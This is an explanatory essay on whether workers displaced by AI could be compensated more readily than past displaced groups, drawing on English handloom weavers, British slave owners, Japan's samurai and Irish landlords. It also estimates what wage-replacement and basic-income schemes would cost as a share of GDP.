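# Why displacement by AI might be easier to cushion than past displacements

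## What it means to cushion a displaced group

When artificial intelligence displaces people who work for a living, they lose the economic role that gave them an income and some bargaining power. A cushion is any arrangement that keeps their living standard from falling, whether cash, public services, assets or legal protection. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether people displaced by AI would get one. When technology or politics made earlier groups dispensable, some received compensation but most did not. People displaced by AI could fare better, because the machines that take over their work may also make the economy much richer, because they can vote and hold legal rights, and because humans may keep owning the machines. They could also fare worse, since no earlier technology threatened to make nearly everyone's labour dispensable at once.

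Politicians have begun to propose ways to cushion displaced workers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported on a US proposal to tax tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. The revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) compares the present mood with the burning of London's first steam mill. Nobody knows how many jobs will go. Equitable Growth, in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, regards that uncertainty as no excuse for waiting, which seems right, if only because funds and benefit systems take years to build.

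### The terms, at one bus company

A city bus company's drivers earn wages because passengers need to travel and nobody else can drive the buses. The drivers are displaced if the company buys software that drives and they find no other work that pays as well. An American union federation raised this complaint 75 years ago. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) quotes the federation on the man "tossed out of a job by a machine", who wants to know what he is supposed to use for money.

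An unemployment benefit is a cushion if it lets a displaced driver keep paying the rent and buying the same food. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* estimates the cost of roughly this kind of scheme for American workers. A buyout is a one-off payment or transfer of assets in exchange for lost income or privileges, such as a company giving each driver two years' pay on the last day and owing nothing more. A buyout is complete once the money arrives, whereas a benefit can be cut in any later budget.

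Before the software came, the drivers also had leverage, the ability to make things worse for others who refuse to pay them. They could stop the city by striking on a Monday morning. Now that the software has replaced them, a strike would stop nothing, so they have lost the leverage that came with the job. They still have some leverage because they can vote, and those with savings can withhold them.

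The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If drivers, mechanics and office staff receive $6 of every $10 in value that the bus company adds, and the owners of the buses and depots receive $4, its labour share is 60 percent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the share for the whole US economy at around 60 percent for over a century. They point out that consumers' ability to buy things depends on this share. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the customer mostly got that money by working.

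When ordinary automation replaces a driver, the driver can retrain as a dispatcher or a nurse. Transformative AI would take those jobs too. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define it as AI that allows unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans. They expect labour's share of income to fall steeply from that point, though perhaps unevenly. If robots lag behind software, a plumber may keep an income for some years after an accountant has lost one. Full displacement is the limiting case, where human labour earns almost nothing.

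### Why losing economic value might mean losing protection

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and states serve ordinary people as well as they do. The first is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on people. A government needs workers producing something it can tax, officials to run its offices, soldiers and police who will obey, and a public that mostly complies without force. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that it goes unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, they explain public schooling and wide political rights partly as concessions by states that needed educated workers and motivated armies.

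AI could gradually remove the need for people's work and cooperation. Firms that replace staff with cheaper systems outcompete firms that don't, so labour's share of income falls. Governments then draw more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, which gives them less reason to educate people or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they live off oil and similar income instead of taxing them. Automated surveillance and policing would also weaken two other checks on governments, soldiers who refuse orders and crowds that the government cannot contain. All of this could happen without a plot or an AI that seeks power, because each step can be a sensible decision for whoever makes it.

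Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution, the obvious way to cushion lost wages, may only move the danger somewhere else. Citizens have economic leverage over a government that depends on their taxes, but the government gains leverage over them when they depend on its payments. Redistribution therefore deepens people's dependence on an institution whose motives have come into doubt.

This argument is about incentives, supported by historical analogies, and it does not establish how strong those incentives would be against laws, habits and elections that push the other way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, objects that if AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it, and if AIs do earn wages, humans can tax them at more than half. Its author expects power to end up with a few people, and guesses that this outcome and a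 catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans with AI technically under control.

This is a serious correction for anyone worried about humanity as a whole, but it helps the bus driver much less, because a driver with no shares is in the same position whoever gets the money. According to the same notes, only a small fraction of humans would own significant capital, and states would lose a reason to look after citizens whose labour has no value. Growiec and colleagues similarly find from their equations that it makes no difference to inequality within a country's population whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains.

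### What might make the AI case easier

Three features of displacement by AI could still make it easier to cushion than past displacements, though each comes with a reason for doubt.

The simplest reason displacement by AI might be easier to cushion is abundance. Suppose wages make up 60 of a national income of 100, and AI then raises the income to 600 while wages vanish. Replacing the old 60 takes a tenth of the new total. No society that displaced a group in the past could count on so large a gain relative to the losses. But the income has to rise before the wages disappear. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which a single firm controls AI, and finds that in the early stages the firm's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces. At that point, a tax on those profits cannot cover the workers' losses by itself.

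The second difference is political and legal standing. The bus drivers are citizens, and their right to vote, sue or claim a benefit never depended on driving a bus. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this to answer fears of disempowerment, arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that redistribution can concentrate on those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that elections can continue while voters lose influence over the decisions that matter. Who is right depends on whether the vote has force in itself or because voters pay taxes, work and could cause unrest. Displacement would weaken it only in the second case. American workers, at least, face AI from a weak position, with union membership at a historic low and an especially stingy safety net, according to Hertel-Fernandez.

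Ownership can also cushion a displaced group. A bus driver who holds shares in the bus company gains something when software replaces her, and if humans own the AI systems, the income from them goes to humans whatever labour is worth. Most bus drivers could still own next to nothing, though, because capital is spread less evenly than labour. Each person has only one brain, but capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

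### Compensation that could happen and compensation that does

Abundance shows at most that compensation is possible. Economists have distinguished possible from actual compensation since 1939, when Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed what is now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. If the driving software saves the bus company and its passengers $100 million a year and costs the drivers $60 million, it passes even if the drivers receive nothing, because the winners could pay them $60 million and keep $40 million. Passing makes a change only a potential Pareto improvement, since an actual one must meet the stricter standard of leaving somebody better off and nobody worse off.

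Kaldor used the example of the English Corn Laws, whose repeal in 1846 hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he thought economists had done their job once they showed that the gains exceeded the losses, and that whether to compensate the landlords was "a political question". Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, wrote that reforms usually went through amid a clash of interests and without compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims".

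Hicks also recorded, in a footnote, the standard excuse for not paying, which is that people should have allowed for the risk. He thought this was probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. AI is an invention, so the excuse will surely come up. It fits partial displacement better than full displacement. A bus driver can prepare for the end of bus driving by saving or learning a second trade. It is hard to see how she could prepare for every trade losing its value at once, except by owning a good deal of capital, which most people who live on wages have never been able to do.

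Jackson and Kanik's model illustrates the gap between possible and actual compensation. Some workers compete with AI (customer service staff, translators, routine coders), some build it (engineers and researchers), and others, such as doctors and teachers, are helped by it but not replaced. As AI improves, total output rises while the first group's wages fall in absolute terms. Taxing the engineers and paying the proceeds to the first group can leave every worker better off than before. The improvement in AI passes the Kaldor-Hicks test with or without this tax, because the test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Full displacement would be harder to cushion in one respect, since there would be no well-paid engineers left to tax and the money would have to come from the owners of capital.

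The test also has a technical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. Comparing money totals leads to similar contradictions when relative prices shift, and AI might shift them a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy with cheap cognition and endless entertainment in which AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A payment that looks like full compensation at the old prices might then fail to cover the rent, so a cushion has to be measured by what it buys. Hicks also noted that almost any way of paying compensation affects production, and the resulting loss should be counted as a cost of the cushion.

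### Living standard, relative standing and power

Suppose the driver gets a generous cushion, so she keeps her flat, eats as well as before and can afford a doctor. Her absolute living standard is safe, but her relative standing, meaning her position compared with other people, may not be. If everyone else's income has risen tenfold, they will outbid her for any better flat. Her political power is a separate matter, and depends on whether anybody who makes decisions still has to take account of her.

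Growth does far more to protect displaced workers' living standards than their relative standing. In Jackson and Kanik's model with competing AI producers, the tax needed to hold displaced workers at their old level of consumption rises at first but later falls, because a richer economy can provide the same support more easily. The tax needed to preserve their share of national income keeps rising as AI improves. A related fear is that people who still own assets could become vastly richer without ever changing their relative positions. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for this from the blog No Set Gauge, which says that once AI does all the work, including founding businesses, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate.

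People who disagree about AI and inequality are often talking about different losses. Millidge (2025), in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, points to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. Readers objected that the heirs of European nobility remain very rich on average. Some families lost everything, but the wealth of the others doesn't contradict Millidge's claim, which was about relative power.

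A cushion could fully protect a group's living standards and still do nothing about its loss of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists as a possible endpoint a world where humans are numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version of this relative disempowerment, and reserve absolute disempowerment for the case where people struggle to meet basic needs in an outwardly wealthy economy. Plenty of people might accept the first if it reliably protected them from the second. But people who can no longer vote out, sue or strike against whoever pays them have no way to enforce the promise of support, so they keep their living standards only for as long as the payer chooses.

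A cushion can therefore be designed and judged against four conditions. Support is affordable if the economy produces enough to pay for it, collectable if a government can get the money from those who have it, deliverable if it reaches people in a form that meets their needs, and durable if it continues after they have lost their leverage. A scheme can meet some of these conditions and fail others. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reported on Bernie Sanders's bill to give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies. The fund would hold about $7 trillion, and an initial 5 percent dividend would give everyone in the country about $1,000 a year. The US economy could afford the total of about $350 billion a year, but collecting it means taking half of several very valuable companies from their present owners. Sending out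 the payments is easy enough, though $1,000 would replace very little of a bus driver's wages. A later Congress could also cut the dividend or sell the stake, perhaps when recipients no longer had any work to withhold.

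## Setting the baseline from past displaced groups

Earlier governments also had to decide what to do for people whose livelihoods were no longer needed, and their decisions give a baseline for AI. Historians have studied four such groups closely enough to compare them: English handloom weavers, British slave owners, Japan's samurai and Irish landlords. An important difference is that only the weavers lost their living to a machine, while the other three groups held privileges that a government wanted to end.

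### Handloom weavers

Cotton weavers, who worked at home on handlooms, prospered between about 1780 and 1800 because new spinning machines made yarn cheap and so increased the demand for weaving. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts their number at 108,000 in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820. But their average weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings (£1) in 1806 to about 8 shillings in 1820 and 6 shillings in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a week's income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers petitioning for help had a reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for them described the same poverty.

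The power loom seems to explain only part of the fall in handloom weavers' earnings, though it is the usual explanation. Earnings had already more than halved by 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms, and the looms gained their large speed advantage only later that decade. Weaving was easy to learn, and many of the people crowding into it were spinners who had lost their work to machines. War had also closed foreign markets. Power looms then made recovery impossible, as their number grew to at least 100,000 by 1833.

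The weavers had few other jobs to move into. Power-loom factories employed about 11,000 people in 1820, and cotton factory wages stayed at around 10 shillings a week. On the price index Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, average real wages economy-wide hardly rose until the 1830s, though a rival index shows more improvement. Cotton was the country's most innovative industry, but for decades its growth did very little for its workers.

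Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, so weavers petitioned Parliament. In May 1808 an MP named Rose proposed a minimum wage for them, which he said their employers had agreed to. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one opponent replied that high wages had drawn too many people into weaving and that a legal minimum would draw in more. The Chancellor of the Exchequer expected employers to keep only their best workers. Rose admitted that he did not believe in the measure himself and withdrew it. When weavers petitioned again in 1809, the same opponent called a legal minimum "the most ruinous principle" any country could adopt.

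These were respectable arguments against a minimum wage, since forcing up the price of handmade cloth would have helped the machines, but they didn't apply to giving weavers money. A committee considered and rejected that in 1811. Its report, in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, called such grants "utterly inefficacious as to every good purpose" and warned that they would raise expectations "unbounded in extent", meaning that if weavers got money, every other trade in trouble would ask for it.

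Bythell (2011), in *The problem of poverty*, describes an elaborate system of public and private charity that kept the weavers alive through the worst slumps but never stopped their decline. The public part was parish relief, which Parliament made harsher in 1834.

### Slave owners

In August 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire and voted £20 million in compensation, all of which went to the slave owners. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) explains that the government borrowed £15 million from a group of London financiers and paid the other £5 million in government stock. Britain had never added so much to its national debt outside wartime. The Treasury has put the sum at 40 percent of the national budget, a figure quoted in Olusoga's *British Treasury's tweet shows slavery still misunderstood*. Some of the resulting debt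 remained outstanding until 2015, according to The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*.

The more than 800,000 people who had been enslaved received no compensation. They also had to keep working for their former owners without pay for up to six years, under a system called apprenticeship, and this unpaid work was part of the owners' compensation.

Researchers at University College London have documented awards to 46,000 owners, according to their submission to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. The average comes to about £435 each, or 27 years of a handloom weaver's earnings at the 1830 rate, though large estates got far more. Many owners who received stock sold it almost at once, and Anson and Bennett presume these owners needed cash.

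When the Colonial Secretary asked the Commons for money to compensate slave owners in July 1833, an MP named Fryer interrupted with "Why should we pay anything?", according to a speaker in a later debate (Hansard, *Distress of the Country*). Owners were paid partly because the law treated enslaved people as property, and the Act's full title promised to compensate "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves". The payment was also, according to Anson and Bennett, part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The owners had influential advocates, among them John Gladstone, a slave owner and politician who, Quartz reports, also helped to calculate the awards.

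Weavers and their allies noticed the contrast. Hansard records that in April 1833 an MP presented a petition from Padiham in Lancashire, where visitors had called on 246 families. Nearly everyone who could work was fully employed, but after rent, fuel and loom repairs the families had about 1 shilling and 3 pence a head each week for food and clothing. A couple of years later, in Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, an MP named Gillon challenged the government to propose £20 million for the weavers as well. He argued that a weaver's property in his labour deserved Parliament's protection as much as any other. Nothing came of his challenge, but after 1833 Parliament could hardly say that large grants to a single class of people were impossible in principle.

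### Samurai

Japan's samurai were hereditary retainers of the shogun, the country's military ruler, or of regional lords, and most lived on stipends measured in rice. The stipends took more than half of a typical lord's budget. The new government that replaced the shogun in 1868 wanted the money for modernisation. After introducing conscription in 1873, it also no longer depended on a warrior class for its army.

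The best-known step came in 1876, when the government turned the stipends into bonds, but it had made most of the savings by then. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, calculates that the shogun's retainers, who had mostly been on the losing side, lost about 80 percent of their stipends in under two years. Elsewhere, the lords had cut their retainers' stipends by 44 percent on average by 1871. From late 1873 the government offered a voluntary buyout worth six years of a hereditary stipend. About 95,000 people applied, but most spent the money on living costs and were soon in difficulty. The government stopped the scheme in 1875.

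The remaining stipends still took about a third of the government's revenue. In August 1876 it abolished them and promised some 310,000 people bonds worth between 5 and 14 years of their income. The bonds had a face value of 174 million yen, close to three times the government's working budget, but the government had to pay only the interest each year and could repay the principal later. Its annual bill fell from 17.6 million yen in 1876 to 11.5 million in 1877. Nakamura also compares what the samurai received with the 34.6 million yen that stipends cost in 1869. Counting interest on the earlier buyout, they ended up with 42 percent of that amount, or about 35 percent by 1878 after inflation. He considers the whole process close to cancelling the stipends without compensation.

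The bond terms proportionally favoured people with small stipends. Interest replaced 88 to 98 percent of their income, against 34 to 44 percent for those with the largest stipends. But the small stipends had become so small that the interest was not enough to live on. A typical lower samurai held 415 yen of bonds, which earned about 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day (100 sen made a yen). A construction labourer earned 24 sen a day, and a poor family needed at least 100 yen a year. The 519 largest holders, mostly former lords, had an average of 60,000 yen each and could live very well on the interest. During the drafting a senior minister, Kido Takayoshi, had objected to the treatment of the upper ranks, and the final version gave slightly more to those with the largest stipends and slightly less to the lower samurai.

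In 1877 Saigō Takamori, a former government leader, led discontented samurai in a rebellion that took eight months to suppress. The inflation that followed pushed down bond prices and left the samurai even poorer. By 1882–83, in the areas with records, they held less than 18 percent of the bonds originally issued. Some found work as officials, teachers, soldiers or policemen. Most became poor or took wage work, while many of the former lords became investors and had their own bank, which paid dividends of 10 to 12 percent.

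### Irish landlords

By 1903 the British government wanted Irish tenant farmers to own the land they worked. That year's Land Act, often called the Wyndham Act, left landlords free to refuse to sell, so the government had to make selling attractive. *The sale of the Leinster estate* (2013) sets out the terms. Landlords received the whole price in cash, instead of the government stock paid under earlier schemes, plus a 12 percent bonus from the government. A landlord who sold an estate for £10,000 therefore got £11,200. The tenants borrowed the £10,000 from the state and repaid it with interest over about 68 years.

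The tenants gained as well. The *Irish Land Act 1903* provided for loans with yearly payments 10 to 40 percent below the old rent, depending partly on when that rent had been fixed. The Irish Farmers Journal's *The Irish land question* attributes this to clever financial engineering, in which the government overpaid the landlords and gave the tenants very long, cheap mortgages. Most Irish tenant farmers came to own their farms under this Act and its 1909 successor, according to *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*.

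Most of the headline cost of about £100 million was lending. According to a 1903 newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand, the outright gift was £12 million and the charge on the Treasury was no more than £390,000 a year, partly offset by £250,000 saved on Irish administration. Of the four arrangements, this was the cheapest for what it achieved. It worked because the land still produced an income from which tenants could repay their loans, whereas a weaver could not have repaid a loan with the income from an obsolete loom.

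Landlords had a lobby, the Irish Landowners' Convention, and spokesmen in both Houses of Parliament. Tenants also had their own MPs. Landlords who sold gave up rents for a lump sum, and *From landlord to rentier* (Mc Carthy, 2017) follows this change up to 1933. How well they lived afterwards depended on what they did with the money, since the state owed them nothing more. Those who waited to sell risked a change in terms, and the Treasury did later revise the bonus. Hansard (1909) shows an MP trying to restore the 12 percent bonus for everyone. Sellers who had signed before 24 November 1908 already had it.

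### What the payments followed

Need explains almost none of the differences in what these groups received. The enslaved had the strongest claim by any ordinary standard and got nothing, and the hungry weavers got parish relief. Slave owners and Irish landlords, who included some of the richest people in the country, got cash or stock they could sell. Political influence and legal title fit the outcomes much better. Slave owners and landlords had both. Japan's lords had influence and a recognised claim, while most samurai had a claim but little influence. The weavers had no influence, and they had no title unless one accepts Gillon's view that labour is property.

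Voice and title usually went together, so these four cases can't show which mattered more. The debts of the Japanese lords help to separate them, because the new government took over these debts and treated creditors differently. Nakamura estimates that domestic lenders effectively lost about 80 percent of what they were owed, and many big Osaka moneylenders went bankrupt. Foreign lenders negotiated and recovered 3.45 million yen out of 4 million, in cash. The government also quietly allowed farmers who had paid taxes in advance to be repaid, because it feared they would revolt. All three groups had a legal claim, but the groups that could cause trouble fared better.

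Another explanation, which I think is at least as good, is that governments paid people whose agreement they needed. Irish landlords could refuse to sell, and slave owners could obstruct abolition. Nakamura argues that Japan's lords did well in exchange for giving up their domains. Ordinary samurai had less to bargain with once the government had conscripts. Mill owners could install power looms without weavers' consent or an Act of Parliament. Unrest alone didn't change that. In 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' wages, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force.

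On this reading, displacement by AI at first resembles the weavers' case, because a company can replace its staff without asking them or the legislature. Unlike the weavers, though, the staff can vote.

### Whether the cases were picked to fit

Four cases is a small sample, and three of them are famous because someone was compensated. Compensation leaves records such as ledgers and parliamentary debates. People who became poor without compensation leave far fewer records, so any list of well-documented cases will make compensation look more common than it was.

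Hand spinners are a good example. The British Academy's *Stranded spinsters* describes hundreds of thousands of job losses by the early nineteenth century, many of them among women and children, and a national government that did nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson, following older historians, take a milder view, in which weaving absorbed much of the displaced labour. Both accounts can be partly true if the new weaving jobs went mainly to men in Lancashire and the losses fell on women elsewhere. Indian weavers did even worse. In the debate over Gillon's £20 million, another MP, Bowring, said that English cloth had destroyed the trade of the weavers of Dacca and that many of them had died of hunger. He was arguing that no wage law could have saved them. Neither the spinners nor the Indian weavers had a political voice or a legal claim, and neither group got anything. This supports the pattern, but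 it also makes the overall record look worse.

Irish tenants fit the pattern less well, because they gained ownership and lower payments even though they had not owned the land. Political voice could therefore sometimes win what legal title did not give. Governments can also break agreements to pay, as India's princes and Native American treaty nations found. None of the four cases comes from a country where every adult could vote, so they provide very little evidence about what a mass electorate would do for displaced workers.

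### What these states could have afforded

Britain could have afforded a substantial one-time payment to the weavers, but supporting them for life at their old standard of living would have been very hard. Shared among 240,000 weavers, £20 million would have given each of them £83, or about five years' earnings at the 1830 rate. That would have been enough to pay for a move or a new trade, if one was available. Invested at 3.5 percent, the rate on the slave owners' stock, it would have added little more than a shilling a week to a weaver's income. Bringing every weaver back to the £1 a week of 1806 would have cost about £8.6 million a year. If £20 million was 40 percent of the budget, the whole budget was about £50 million, so this would have taken about a sixth of it, and more if the subsidy attracted newcomers.

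Japan had much less room to support its displaced samurai. If the government had taken all the bonds of the 519 richest recipients and shared the interest among the 262,000 lower samurai, each would have gained about 6 yen a year. The gap between their bond income and a poor family's costs was 70 yen or more. Closing it entirely would have taken roughly 30 to 40 percent of the working budget every year, on top of the interest already due. A fairer settlement would have helped the lower samurai a little, but only a much richer country could have supported them all.

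If AI creates great wealth, it would remove the obstacle that Japan faced. More wealth would not have helped the weavers much, because Parliament could already raise £20 million when it wanted to.

| Group | What they received | Cost to the state | Voice and title | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers, about 240,000 in 1820 | Parish relief and charity; no grant or minimum wage | No national grant | Very few votes; no title except to their own labour | Earnings fell by about 70 percent between 1806 and 1830 |
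| British slave owners, about 46,000 | £20 million, plus up to six years of unpaid labour from the people freed | £20 million, about 40 percent of the budget | Strong voice; legal title | Many quickly turned stock into cash; the people freed got nothing |
| Japan's samurai and lords, about 310,000 in 1876 | Bonds worth 5 to 14 years of stipends that were already much reduced | Yearly cost fell from 34.6 million yen in 1869 to about 14.5 million | Lords had influence, most samurai little; hereditary claim | Many lords became investors; most samurai became poor or took wage work; some rebelled |
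| Irish landlords who sold under the 1903 Act | Full price in cash plus a 12 percent bonus | About £100 million in loans for tenants to repay, plus a planned £12 million gift | Strong voice; legal title | Exchanged rents for capital; most tenant farmers became owners |

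## Working out what full support would cost

The cost of supporting displaced workers depends on the living standard a government wants them to have. If software replaces a bus driver who earns $50,000 a year, the government could aim for any of four very different targets.

- A poverty floor gives her enough for basic needs, around $16,000 a year for a single American adult.
- Today's living standard gives her $50,000 a year for good, adjusted for prices.
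- The no-AI path gives her what she would have earned if AI had changed neither growth nor labour's share of income. With ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, that is about $61,000 after ten years.
- A fixed share of the economy raises her income as fast as the national average. If AI makes income per head grow by 10 percent a year, she gets about $130,000 after ten years.

As the economy grows, a poverty floor or today's living standard costs a smaller share of national income each year, because the bill stays the same. The no-AI path also takes a shrinking share as long as AI lifts growth above 2 percent. Growth doesn't reduce the relative cost of guaranteeing workers a fixed share of national income. If workers used to receive 60 percent and a government wants to keep it that way after their wages vanish, the bill stays at 60 percent however rich the country becomes.

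Jackson and Kanik's model, in which some workers compete with AI and others build it, illustrates the difference. Suppose the two groups are equally large and equally important in production, and that only engineers build AI. When AI is four times as productive as when firms first adopted it, the competing workers' wages have halved and the engineers' wages have doubled. A 25 percent tax on the engineers would then be enough to keep the other workers' incomes at their old level, and the tax never needs to be higher than that. Once AI is 100 times as productive, 9 percent is enough. Keeping the two groups' incomes equal, as they were at the start, would require a tax of 37.5 percent when AI is four times as productive and 49.5 percent when it is 100 times as productive.

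Governments may find it hard to stick to a cheap target. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what would happen to the US budget if AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. After 30 years, federal debt would be lower than projected by 39 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Most of the improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security pensions, for instance, rise only with prices once a person has retired. But the improvement may be smaller than estimated, because policymakers have for decades kept most spending outside the big pension and health programmes roughly constant as a share of GDP. If they did the same with support for displaced workers, its cost would grow with the economy,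 even if the original target was cheap.

Some economists see good reasons for a fixed share. Growiec and colleagues find that a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of work, can hold down inequality in the long run only if it rises with income from capital. But the no-AI path is the natural target for judging whether AI has left workers worse off. A driver who still gets $50,000 after ten years is no poorer than before, but she gets $11,000 a year less than she would have without AI.

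### Replacing lost wages

In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how much money it would take to keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. Workers' total income is the size of the economy multiplied by labour's share of it, so a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth just as much.

Suppose income per head is 100 today and workers receive 60 of it. Without AI, growth of 2 percent a year would raise their 60 to about 73 after ten years. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, income per head reaches 163 by then, and 73 is only 45 percent of that. Workers therefore break even if their share falls from 60 to 45 percent. If it falls further, somebody has to transfer the difference to them:

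Transfer as a share of GDP = initial labour share × (no-AI growth factor ÷ AI growth factor) − new labour share

A growth factor is the economy's final size divided by its starting size. It is 1.22 after ten years of 2 percent growth and 1.63 after ten years of 5 percent growth. A negative result means that workers as a group are better off even without a transfer.

Tabarrok applies this to three views of AI. The first follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to replace few workers profitably. The second, which Tabarrok shares, is that automation will also create new tasks for people. In the third, which follows Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income while the economy grows extremely fast.

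| View of AI | Yearly growth | Labour share after ten years | Share needed for the no-AI path | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks automated | 2.1% | 56.6% | 59.4% | 2.7% of GDP |
| New tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 48.9% | None |
| Most labour income displaced | 10% | 22.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% of GDP |

(The rounded figures in the top row give 2.8 percent, slightly more than Tabarrok's 2.7.)

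He concludes that compensation is a surprisingly modest problem if growth is fast, but the 5.3 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed growth rate and labour share. If labour's share falls to 22.9 percent but growth is only 5 percent, the transfer comes to 22 percent of GDP, and at 2 percent growth it comes to 37 percent. Each further percentage point that labour's share loses adds a percentage point of GDP to the transfer. The transfer in the Amodei scenario is small largely because people still earn more than a fifth of a much bigger national income.

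Under full displacement, workers earn nothing, and the transfer has to cover all the wages they would have earned without AI. After ten years, this costs 45 percent of GDP at 5 percent growth and 28 percent at 10 percent growth. After twenty years at 10 percent growth, it costs 13 percent. These figures are for replacing wages before tax. A government could pay out less and leave workers with the same take-home pay, but it would also lose the taxes on those wages, which would cancel most of the saving.

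Growth of 5 or 10 percent a year is also well above what the United States has now. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis page *GDP Price Index* (2026), the economy grew at annual rates of 2.5 and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026, and the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent. These rates include population growth, so growth per person was a little lower. Views of the next few years differ hugely. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, give scenarios for 2030 ranging from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to total growth of 15 percent a year.

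### Paying for a poverty floor

Giving $15,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $5.1 trillion, or 17 percent of the country's 2024 GDP of $29.3 trillion. Opponents of basic income tend to quote costs of this kind. Cato Institute's *Debatable*, from a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of $1,000 a month for every American at $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. (Multiplying by the whole population gives more like $4.1 trillion.)

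This is the gross cost, which includes money that the government gives to people and then takes back from them in tax. The net cost counts only the money that moves from some people to others. *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967-2024*, co-written by Karl Widerquist, a longtime researcher on basic income, estimates the net cost of a scheme that gives each adult $16,000 and each child $8,000. A special tax takes 50 cents of every dollar of other income until it has recovered the whole grant. A single adult with no other income keeps all $16,000. One who earns $20,000 pays back $10,000 and is $6,000 better off, and one who earns $32,000 pays back the whole grant. The gross cost is $4.86 trillion, but the net cost is $784 billion, or 2.67 percent of GDP.

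The same scheme, adjusted for prices, would have cost 9.35 percent of GDP in 1967. Its net cost in real dollars has hardly changed since then, while the economy has grown more than threefold. That is good evidence that growth makes a fixed floor cheaper relative to GDP. But a lower relative cost does not guarantee that a country will adopt one. The United States still has no such floor, and about one American in ten was below the official poverty line in 2024.

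The floor gets cheaper relative to the economy only if it rises no faster than prices. The official American poverty line is adjusted only for inflation. European poverty measures commonly follow typical incomes, and the cost of a floor that did the same would stay much closer to a fixed share of the economy.

Widerquist's net estimate is low mainly because of people's wages, so it is a poor guide to what an income floor would cost under full displacement. A single bus driver earning $50,000 adds nothing to the net cost while she works, but she would add $16,000 if she lost her job and had no other income. Most people own too little capital to make up for lost wages. If nine in ten people had no other income, the scheme would have to transfer about $4.4 trillion a year, or 15 percent of 2024 GDP. That is more than five times the net estimate and not far below the gross cost.

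The table therefore uses the gross cost of the $15,000 floor. It shows what each target would cost as a share of GDP under full displacement, assuming the population stays constant and growth is per head.

| Target | At 2024 GDP | After 10 years at 5% growth | After 10 years at 10% growth | After 20 years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty floor of $15,000 a head | 17% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
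| Today's living standard | 60% | 37% | 23% | 9% |
| No-AI path | 60% | 45% | 28% | 13% |
| Fixed 60 percent share | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

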